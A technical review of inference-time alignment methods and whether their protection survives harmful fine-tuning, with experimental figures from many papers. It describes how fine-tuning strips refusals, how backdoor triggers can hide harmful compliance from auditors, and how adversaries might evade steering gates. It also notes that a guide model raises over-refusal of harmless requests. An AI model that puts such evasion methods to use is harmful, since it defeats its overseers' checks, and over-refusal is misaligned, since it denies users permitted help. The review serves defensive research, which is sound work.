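# Steering a language model towards harmlessness at inference time, and whether the protection survives fine-tuning

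## How safety training is stored in a model's weights, and how fine-tuning removes it

Inference-time alignment means making a language model's outputs safer as the model generates them, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. In many of these methods, a separate *guide model* that has had safety training steers the *target model*, which answers the user. Ordinary safety training changes the target's own weights, and anyone who can train the model further can change them again, so a safeguard kept outside those weights might survive further training. Whether it does depends first on what safety training changes inside a model and how further training reverses it.

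### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. (Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that turns up in many of the experiments, has 32.) The numbers that come out of a layer are the model's *activations*. From the last layer's activations the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

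p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the *next-token distribution*. The software picks a token from it, adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Whoever runs this loop can use inference-time methods, which alter the activations or the probabilities at any step without changing the weights.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, only teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text. The resulting *base model* has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers add refusals afterwards. In *supervised fine-tuning* they collect prompts together with the answers they want; in an example that Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, give, the prompt asks how to make a bomb and the answer is an apology and a refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

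L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted answer. The loss falls as the refusal's tokens become more probable.

*Preference training* trains a model on comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to produce responses that this reward model scores highly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods that use fewer resources. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human feedback with a model's own critiques, and direct preference optimization learns directly from the ranked pairs, without a reward model.

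Safety training stores the tendency to refuse in the same weights as knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component. The loss is computed the same way whatever the target answer is, so replacing the refusals in the training data with compliant answers trains the model towards complying.

Fine-tuning does not have to update every weight. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, explain the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million frozen, which makes fine-tuning cheap enough for a hobbyist. Freezing W does not protect the model's refusals, because the model still uses W + BA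 when it answers the user.

### How little training it takes

The standard demonstration comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They worked with two models of the day: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only by uploading data to OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They assembled 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, a benchmark that later papers call HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score a 5. (The starting rates in the table vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

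| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama it took five updates of the weights. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged them. They trained the model to introduce itself as absolutely obedient and to begin its responses to harmless tasks with an affirmative phrase.

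One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers, also raised the rate on both models, though by much less than the harmful examples did. Higher learning rates and smaller batches made the loss of safety worse, but extra passes over the data did not reliably do so.

Newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The ASR of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand helped only a little. When the team first trained a copy of the Llama model on roughly 10,000 refusals, its ASR fell to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised it to 59.6%.

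The Llama model also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, so a careful customer might have noticed that something had gone wrong. LoRA did much less damage. With the same 100 examples, the ASR ended at 2.4%, slightly below where it had started, and it took 5,000 examples to raise it to 44.8%. Whether a hundred harmless examples destroy safety therefore depends on the training method.

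### Why refusals come off so easily

Much of the explanation lies in which part of an answer safety training affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with the base models underneath them. They took harmful instructions with harmful answers already written out, fed both models the answer one token at a time, and measured at each position how far apart the two next-token distributions lay. Their measure was the KL divergence:

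D = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where P is the safety-trained model's distribution and Q the base model's. It is zero when the two coincide. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and far smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

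Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful output on 68.6% of the prompts, but on only 16.4% when its answer had to begin "I cannot", and on 2.1% when it had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A few well-chosen opening tokens can therefore reproduce much of the effect of safety training, which is one reason why some inference-time methods mix in a guide model's probabilities only at the start of the answer.

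Neither of the usual training methods teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't write example answers that start giving a bomb recipe and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for responses it generates itself, and once those all begin with a refusal, there is hardly ever a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

This means an attacker has to change little to remove the refusals. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so the loss and the gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, are largest on those tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. To test the explanation, the team rewrote the fine-tuning loss to keep the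 probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. The same kind of attack then reached an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. An attacker who has the weights has no reason to use the rewritten loss, so it helps only when a provider runs the fine-tuning. The same is true of part of *Antibody*, one of several attempts to make refusals resist fine-tuning.

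"A few tokens deep" refers to positions in the text. Guo and colleagues studied depth through the model's layers instead, with more hopeful results. They decoded each layer's activations at the first position of the answer into tokens. After benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose higher. Copying in the final layer's activations from the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the refusal signal's lost margin over the compliant one. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after a 100-example fine-tuning run. Even forcing the answer to begin with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 refusals, though only from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256.

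Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to outweigh the refusal signal without erasing it, which is encouraging for attempts to steer a damaged model back towards refusing at inference time. But these models were fine-tuned only on harmless data, and the results don't establish that a model trained at length on harmful answers keeps as much of the signal.

### Accident, removal and absence

Researchers often call a target model "unaligned" without saying why it is unaligned. Models can be unaligned for different reasons, and evidence from one kind does not automatically apply to another.

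A school that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own teaching material may accidentally remove some of the chatbot's refusals, and it is hard to predict how many. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama and a small Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. Harmfulness rose in every case, but for one configuration the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Most of the increase seems to come from the novelty of the answers, since the Llama model's safety declined far less when it was trained on its own answers to the same questions.

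Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later got different results. They used LoRA and chose their training settings by how well the model did its new task. Both 8-billion-parameter models they tested were generally about as safe after fine-tuning as before, apart from erratic scores on tasks with one-word answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the prompts before training on school mathematics and 8.5% afterwards. Benign fine-tuning therefore risks weakening a model's safety training, but doesn't reliably do so.

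Harmful fine-tuning removes refusals much more consistently, because the attacker picks the data and can keep training until the model stops refusing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used LoRA to fine-tune six models from four families on 100 harmful examples each. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from above 90% to near zero in all six. The attack also works when harmful examples are a minority of the data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of an ordinary classification task with harmful ones mixed in. When 5% of the data was harmful, 34.9% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, and when 20% was harmful, 54.1% were.

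An attacker can also hide the removal. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three nonsense words followed them. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain benchmark, low enough that an auditor might well have passed it, and 63.3% with the words added.

A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it has no refusal training to lose, but it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones surprisingly well. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of three base models and measured how well the classifiers ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions of the models. Models thus seem to learn to recognise harmful requests mostly in pretraining, and to act on that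 recognition mostly in safety training. Base models are convenient for testing a defence, but no one has trained them to comply with harmful requests, so a defence's success on one is weak evidence that it would work on a model an attacker has fine-tuned.

### What the safety figures count

A model that refuses every request gets the best possible ASR, so ASR should be read alongside *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It is unclear how closely the two measures are linked. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that some had low rates of harmful output but also refused more benign requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a mean over-refusal rate of 11.9%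 across 72 models and no overall correlation with safety violations, although among the consistently safe models, the more cautious members of a family tended to refuse more.

Both measures need a judge, human or automated, to decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer, and the choice of judge can change the result more than the defence does. The simplest method is string matching, which searches for "I'm sorry" and a few dozen similar phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. The alternatives are classifiers trained to detect unsafe text and large models given a written rubric. In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran several judges on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs. After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, string matching flagged 44.6% of the answers, the GPT-4 judge 31.8% and OpenAI's moderation classifier 1.8%.

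The gaps arise partly because string matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, one fine-tuned model wrote an article concluding that there is no link. String matching flagged it, while GPT-4 rated it harmless. Moderation classifiers make the opposite error. They look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss a politely written malware tutorial. Lee and colleagues found that refusal patterns and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard rated it safe.

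The ranking of methods can also depend on what is measured. In a comparison by Akram and colleagues, the defence with the least flagged content was not the one that kept the most refusals, though with ten prompts and a single run per method, this is weak evidence at best. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and found it safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

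Damaged models are also hard to score for safety, because they sometimes stop making sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions until it answered nearly every prompt, including harmful ones, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. String matching would do no better, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase, such as an apology, as harmful.

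## The argument that protection outside the weights survives fine-tuning

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, but so far they have mostly just delayed attackers. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and tested six on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, for three passes over the data at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability, which an attacker doesn't want. But the developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker can then keep training for as long as it takes.

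Inference-time alignment seems to offer protection that survives fine-tuning, because training a model's weights should not remove a protection that is outside them. But the argument has unstated steps, and much depends on what "outside the weights" means.

### What counts as inference-time alignment

Definitions of inference-time alignment require the weights to stay fixed, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) and *SDA* (2025), but they differ on which methods count. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit of attacks and defences, includes methods that edit the prompt beforehand or check the output afterwards. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts prompting as the simplest kind of inference-time alignment, but adds that it often works poorly.

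In the broad sense, a method is inference-time alignment if someone applies it while the model handles a request and it makes the answer safer without changing the model's weights.

This definition covers only what happens during the request, so a method that meets it can still involve special training beforehand. The method can leave the weights alone and still rely on something that earlier training put into them. One way to test for this is to change the weights while keeping the inference-time part fixed. If the protection goes away, at least some of it depended on the weights.

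### Safety prompts and secret triggers

A safety system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the model to be helpful but avoid harm. Fine-tuning cannot alter this text. In one test from *The Safety Operator* (2026), a safety instruction cut the attack success rate from 26.53% to 13.81%, while over-refusal rose from 11.59% to 19.59%.

But a prompt only helps if the model has learned to act on it. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave a safety prompt to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training in following instructions. The model refused 14.3% of harmful requests with the prompt and 16.9% without it. The prompt relies on a tendency to refuse that is stored in the weights, where fine-tuning can erase it.

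Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence of this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and tested it with 400 direct harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero with Meta's recommended safety prompt. When they used that prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the ASR rose to 18.08%. When they left it out of fine-tuning and restored it only at inference, the ASR was 1.08%. The model solved slightly fewer of the mathematics test problems this way, 30.0% compared with 33.5% when the prompt was used in both stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, with an ASR of 27.00% when the prompt was used in both stages and 4.50% when it was used only at inference. Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", or PTST.

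Both versions of the Llama model received the same prompt at inference and differed only in their weights, yet one was about seventeen times as likely to comply with a harmful request. The protection therefore can't come from the text alone. Lyu and colleagues write that they don't yet understand the mechanism. One plausible reading is that fine-tuning with the prompt in place teaches the model to associate it with ordinary helpful answers, which weakens the prompt's link with caution, and that leaving the prompt out of training preserves that link. But the damage isn't limited to the exact wording used in training, because a model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt was also less safe when the team tested it with a different safety prompt. PTST meets the definition of inference-time alignment, but it works by protecting a learned response from one particular course of training.

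Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, create the learned response deliberately, borrowing from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden phrase appears. Here, the provider of a fine-tuning service trains the model to associate a hidden phrase with refusing, by mixing 11 refusals into the customer's training data, each preceded by the same 150 random tokens. The provider later puts those tokens in front of every request without showing them to the customer.

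To test it, the team fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and counted the harmful prompts that each model failed to refuse:

| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| 11 ordinary refusals in the training data | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| 11 refusals with the secret trigger | 3.64% | 14.91% |

An ablation on the Llama model tested the trigger and the special training separately. Adding the trigger at inference to the model trained on ordinary refusals lowered its ASR only from 34.91% to 33.09%. Removing the trigger from the specially trained model raised its ASR from 3.64% to 26.18%. The trigger tokens therefore do almost nothing without the special training, which links them to refusal in the weights. A customer who could continue training the model without the provider's examples might well erase that link.

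Lyu and colleagues designed PTST for a well-meaning owner whose users can only send prompts. Yi and colleagues later gave PTST and the secret trigger a harder test, against a hostile customer who mixes harmful examples into an ordinary training task. As the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%, the share of unsafe answers from Gemma-3-4B rose from 3.7% to 19.7% with PTST and from 5.0% to 22.5% with the trigger. Both methods still helped a good deal, since 53.8% of answers were unsafe with 25% harmful data and no defence. The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the different harmful shares, 6.0% of answers were unsafe with the trigger on Llama-3-8B, but 42.1% were on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

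Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, got worse results still. Their customer's data was 10% harmful, and the harmful requests came in disguises that the model's safety training had not covered. One disguise, prefix injection, tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. Against it, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 78.4% with PTST and 79.0% with the trigger, compared with 78.2% with neither. On undisguised requests the figures were 27.8%, 36.2% and 38.8%. (Jiang and Pan started from the base model and gave it their own safety training, which may be part of the reason why the trigger did so much better in its original tests.)

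### The five premises

An inference-time method can stop working, then, even though nobody has touched it. The argument that protection outside the weights survives an adversary's fine-tuning needs all of the following:

1. The guidance comes from something that the adversary's fine-tuning does not change.
2. The guidance runs on every request.
3. It switches on when the altered model receives a harmful request.
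4. The altered model's output still follows it.
5. The adversary cannot shape the fine-tuning to defeat it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about how the system is built and deployed, and an auditor with access could check them by inspection. Premises 3 and 4 are about how a particular altered model behaves, so testing them requires experiments, and they may be true of one model and false of another. Premise 5 extends the claim to models that an adversary might build in the future specifically to get past the guidance, so no finite set of experiments can establish it. Researchers can only attack the method as hard as they know how and see whether it holds, and the 72 runs in *A Few Steps Further* illustrate the risk of stopping too early.

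Chawla and colleagues make the strongest claim for this kind of protection. Their method, ALIGNBEAM, mixes the next-token probabilities of a small safety-trained guide model into the opening of the target's answer. They conclude that safety alignment is "not an intrinsic property of a model's weights", because a separately maintained guide can supply it at inference time. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the guide's refusals depend on its own weights, and fine-tuning it on a hundred harmful examples would probably remove them as easily as in other models. A more defensible claim is that a target model can give safe answers even when its own weights no longer produce them.

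The experiments support that version fairly well for models that nobody set out to corrupt. Chawla and colleagues used one 3-billion-parameter guide with five targets: specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two base models. On AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. They also fine-tuned a safety-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on conversations about wealth management. On the Sorry-Bench benchmark, fine-tuning lowered the share of its answers that the judge rated safe from 83.6% to 75.7%, and ALIGNBEAM raised it to 85.0%. But on WildJailbreak, whose prompts wrap the harmful request in several sentences of framing, ALIGNBEAM lowered the share of safe answers from 81.4% to 62.9%.

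We can't learn much about an adversary from these results. The specialists had lost their refusals, or never had them, as a by-product of learning something else. Nobody had trained them to comply with harmful requests or to ignore a guide. All the prompts were single messages of at most 200 tokens, and Chawla and colleagues state that they didn't try attacks designed around their method. Their results are evidence that premises 3 and 4 often hold after benign training, but they don't test premise 5.

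InferAligner makes a narrower claim, that developers can separate harmlessness from training for usefulness. They train the target model only for its task, and at inference they steer its activations towards refusal with vectors from a safety-trained model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the steered models were exactly as accurate as the unsteered ones on financial, medical and mathematical questions, and their attack success rate on direct harmful requests fell from between 31.6% and 38.4% to zero. The claim is about how to divide the work of building a model, so it could be true even if an adversary could easily defeat the steering. The tests also started from base models, which had no safety training to remove.

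### Three settings

How many of the premises are in doubt depends on who chooses the training data and who runs the finished model.

In the mildest setting, an operator fine-tunes the model for a benign purpose, such as a bank that wants an assistant for its financial advisers. The operator controls both the training and the software that runs the model, and wants the guidance to work. Nobody is shaping the fine-tuning to defeat it, so premise 5 is not an issue. Premise 2 holds as long as the operator accepts the slowdown, which is roughly fivefold for an 8-billion-parameter model with ALIGNBEAM's default settings. Premises 3 and 4 are less certain, because ordinary training may happen to shift whatever the guidance relies on. Users may still send jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but they cannot access the weights.

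In hosted fine-tuning, a hostile customer uploads the data, and the provider trains the model and serves it. The provider can therefore run the guidance on every request and keep the guide out of the customer's reach. It also has a motive to do so because, as Yi and colleagues point out, it could be legally liable for what the model produces. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are all in doubt. The customer chooses the data and can plan it carefully, as Qi and colleagues did when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when the prompt included three nonsense words. But the customer, who can query the finished model, can't inspect the guide, change the loss or decide how the provider runs the training.

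An adversary who holds released weights is not limited in this way. In the threat model that Zloczower and colleagues use, this attacker picks the data, the loss, the optimizer and the length of training. The attacker also runs the model afterwards and can leave the guidance out. Premise 2 then fails, and premise 1 can remain true without protecting anyone, because nobody is using the intact guide. Zloczower and colleagues object that nothing enforces defences inside the weights after release. That objection applies at least as strongly to a defence that the adversary has to choose to run.

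| Setting | Who chooses the training data | Who runs the model | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a benign purpose | The operator | The operator | Whether the guidance still switches on (3) and still works (4) after ordinary training |
| Hostile customer of hosted fine-tuning | The customer | The provider | The same two, and whether the customer can train against the guidance (5) |
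| Adversary with released weights | The adversary | The adversary | Whether the guidance runs at all (2); if it does, also 3, 4 and 5 |

### Whether the guidance is really separate

Premise 1 depends mainly on how a method is built. Every method has a signal that steers the answer and settings, such as how strongly to steer. Some also have a *gate*, which determines whether to intervene. An adversary may be able to reach some of these parts but not others.

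The clearest case is a second model that the customer's data never touches. As their own defence, Jiang and Pan trained a separate language model to sort harmful requests from harmless ones and placed it in front of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. The ASR was 0.1% on direct requests and at most 0.9% on disguised ones. These rates were identical for all three of the legitimate tasks that the customer mixed with the harmful data, as we would expect if fine-tuning can't reach the protection. With PTST, the ASR on direct requests ranged from 21.5% to 33.1% depending on the task. However, the second model doubled the memory needed, from 26.3 to 52.6 gigabytes.

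A provider that fine-tunes with LoRA may already have a guide, because the model without the added matrices is the original safety-trained model. The provider could use it as the guide without storing a second set of full weights, but would still have to run the model twice.

InferAligner satisfies premise 1 only in part. Its steering vector comes from a safety-trained model that the adversary's training doesn't alter. But its gate uses the target model's own activations to detect harmful requests, and fine-tuning can change those activations. The developer can recompute the gate for each new target, which should help with accidental drift, but an adversary's training would still affect the activations the gate uses.

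A method's settings can also tie it to the target model's weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that steers fine-tuned models back towards safety without further training. Its results depend on tuning the steering strength and a second setting separately for each fine-tuned variant. A benign operator or a hosting provider can repeat this tuning after every training run, but protection fitted to one version of the model may not work on the next.

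Some inference-time methods fail premise 1. The taxonomy in *SDA* separates methods that add an outside component from those that rely on the target model's own abilities, for instance by having it criticise and revise its own draft. After harmful fine-tuning, the same altered weights produce both the draft and the criticism. Chawla and colleagues raise this objection to RAIN, a method in which a model evaluates its text as it generates it and rewinds when it finds a problem. RAIN needs the model to have some existing disposition towards safety, which fine-tuning may have removed.

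Strictly speaking, a safety prompt passes, because fine-tuning doesn't change its text. But this means very little, because the protection depends almost entirely on whether the fine-tuned model still follows the prompt, which is premise 4. A guide model contributes much more of the protection, because it separately classifies the request as harmful or not and can provide the opening words of the refusal.

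Protection that fails premise 1 can still survive an attack, and *MetaDefense* is an example. Before customers get the model, the provider trains it to label requests as harmful or harmless. At inference, the software adds a question to the user's request, asking which it is, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. If "harmful" is more probable, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the model begins to answer, and the software repeats the check on the unfinished text at intervals. These checks depend on the weights that the customer fine-tunes. Even so, after the attack with 10% harmful data, Jiang and Pan measured an ASR of 1.0% on direct requests and 7.2% on the most successful disguise.

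This is probably because the customer's examples taught the model to answer harmful requests but not to call them harmless. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that benign fine-tuning outweighs the refusal signal without erasing it. Training tends to disturb the behaviour it targets and may leave related abilities more or less intact. But an adversary who learned the wording of the question could add training examples with the wrong label, which would be a much harder test. A separate guide isn't exposed to this attack, whatever the customer uploads, and this is the real advantage of satisfying premise 1.

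Keeping the guide separate from the target also preserves the guide's faults. ALIGNBEAM raised the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused from 11.0% to 22.3% on one test set. Changing the mixing strength made little difference, because the caution came from the guide. Chawla and colleagues also warn that a misaligned guide could steer a target towards harm. It therefore matters who holds the guide. A hosting provider can keep it on its own servers, but a developer who releases it with the target gives an adversary both sets of weights, so the adversary can fine-tune the guide too.

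## Steering activations with a vector from a safety-trained model

With InferAligner, the operator runs the guide model once, on 128 prompts, and keeps one vector for each layer they want to steer. The guide does not have to run alongside the target, so the method takes much less compute than ALIGNBEAM. But the guide can contribute only a dozen or so directions, which stay the same whatever the user asks.

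### How InferAligner works

To find a direction, Wang and colleagues ran a model on 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to begin its answer. Then they subtracted the harmless average from the harmless prompts' counterpart, the harmful average, and scaled the result to length 1:

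v′ₗ = (1/64) Σᵢ aₗ(Pᵢ⁻) − (1/64) Σⱼ aₗ(Pⱼ⁺)

vₗ = v′ₗ / ‖v′ₗ‖

Here aₗ(P) stands for the activations at layer l on prompt P, the prompts marked minus are harmful, and those marked plus are harmless.

The operator does this for both models. The guide's vector, ŝ, does the steering. The target's own vector, s, serves only to decide whether the gate opens:

gₗ = 1 if aₗ(P) · sₗ + bₗ > 0, and 0 otherwise

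The dot product measures how far the prompt's activations lie in the harmful direction. The offset bₗ is the negative of its average over the 128 prompts. Since half of the prompts are harmful, the threshold falls midway between the harmful and harmless averages.

If the gate opens, the software adds the guide's vector to the target's activations:

xₗ = x′ₗ + α · gₗ · ŝₗ

When the gate opens, InferAligner adds the vector to the target model's activations at every token position and, in the 7-billion-parameter models, at layers 12 to 23. The strength α was 4 for nearly all the models. If the gate stays shut, InferAligner leaves the target model's computation unchanged.

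Adding one model's vector to another model's activations only makes sense if the same directions mean roughly the same thing in both. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say they assume that someone has released a safety-trained model built on the same base model as the target. For operators without one, they suggest a simpler system that returns a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens.

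### The gate in two dimensions

Activations in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let s = (1, 0), b = −2, α = 4 and ŝ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Prompt | Activations | Gate score | Activations after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 0.5) | 3 − 2 = 1, open | (3 + 2.4, 0.5 + 3.2) = (5.4, 3.7) |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1, shut | (1, 2) |
| The same harmful prompt after fine-tuning | (1.8, 0.5) | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, shut | (1.8, 0.5) |

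In the last row, fine-tuning has moved the harmful prompt's activations slightly towards the harmless side. The guide's vector is unchanged and would steer the model as strongly as before, but the software never adds it. The gate is either open or shut, so a prompt that narrowly misses the threshold gets none of the vector's protection.

The operator can often repair this by running the 128 prompts through the altered model and recomputing s and b. Suppose the harmful prompts used to average 3 along the first axis and the harmless ones 1, which gives b = −2. If fine-tuning has lowered the harmful average to 1.8 and changed nothing else, the direction is still (1, 0) and b becomes −1.4. The harmful prompt now scores 0.4 and the gate opens, while the harmless prompt scores −0.4 and the gate stays shut.

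The repaired gate has a narrower margin, 0.4 on either side of the threshold instead of 1. Real prompts scatter around their averages, so more of them would fall on the wrong side of it. The operator could also raise b by hand, as Wang and colleagues suggest for extra safety. With b at −1.7, the gate would open for the moved prompt without refitting, but harmless prompts would again lie closer to the threshold.

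Wang and colleagues computed the gate from each target model after fine-tuning it, so their experiments in effect already include the repair. The results show how well a freshly computed gate works, but not how quickly one computed before fine-tuning would fail.

Refitting the gate is less reliable against an adversary. If training has brought the harmful and harmless averages together, the gate can barely separate them. The operator's prompts may also differ from the attacker's. A hostile customer could train in a hidden trigger, like the nonsense words that Qi and colleagues used, and that training might change the activations only for prompts containing the trigger. The refitted gate would then sort all 128 of the operator's prompts correctly, and the operator would have no sign that anything was wrong.

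### Results on specialist models

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B model separately on finance, medicine and mathematics, mixing ordinary conversations into each training set. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the guide. They measured the ASR on the AdvBench instructions they had not used to find the vectors, and a jailbreak ASR on 500 prompts that wrapped 50 of those instructions in ten jailbreaks. Accuracy is the score on the specialist task.

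The InferAligner paper compared its method with two prompting methods. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with text that discourages harmful content. Goal Priority tells the model to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Three other baselines used training: direct preference optimization (DPO) after the specialist training, specialist training with 100 safety examples mixed into the data, and specialist training that started from the chat model instead of the base model.

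Each cell gives the figures for finance / medicine / mathematics, in per cent:

| Method | ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 25.0 / 29.2 / 14.9 | 34.8 / 25.8 / 37.2 | 92.8 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
| Goal Priority | 21.3 / 11.0 / 7.5 | 25.8 / 13.6 / 4.2 | 92.4 / 43.8 / 39.3 |
| DPO | 0.0 / 4.6 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 20.4 / 11.6 | 93.0 / 41.6 / 26.8 |
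| 100 safety examples | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
| Starting from the chat model | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |
| InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |

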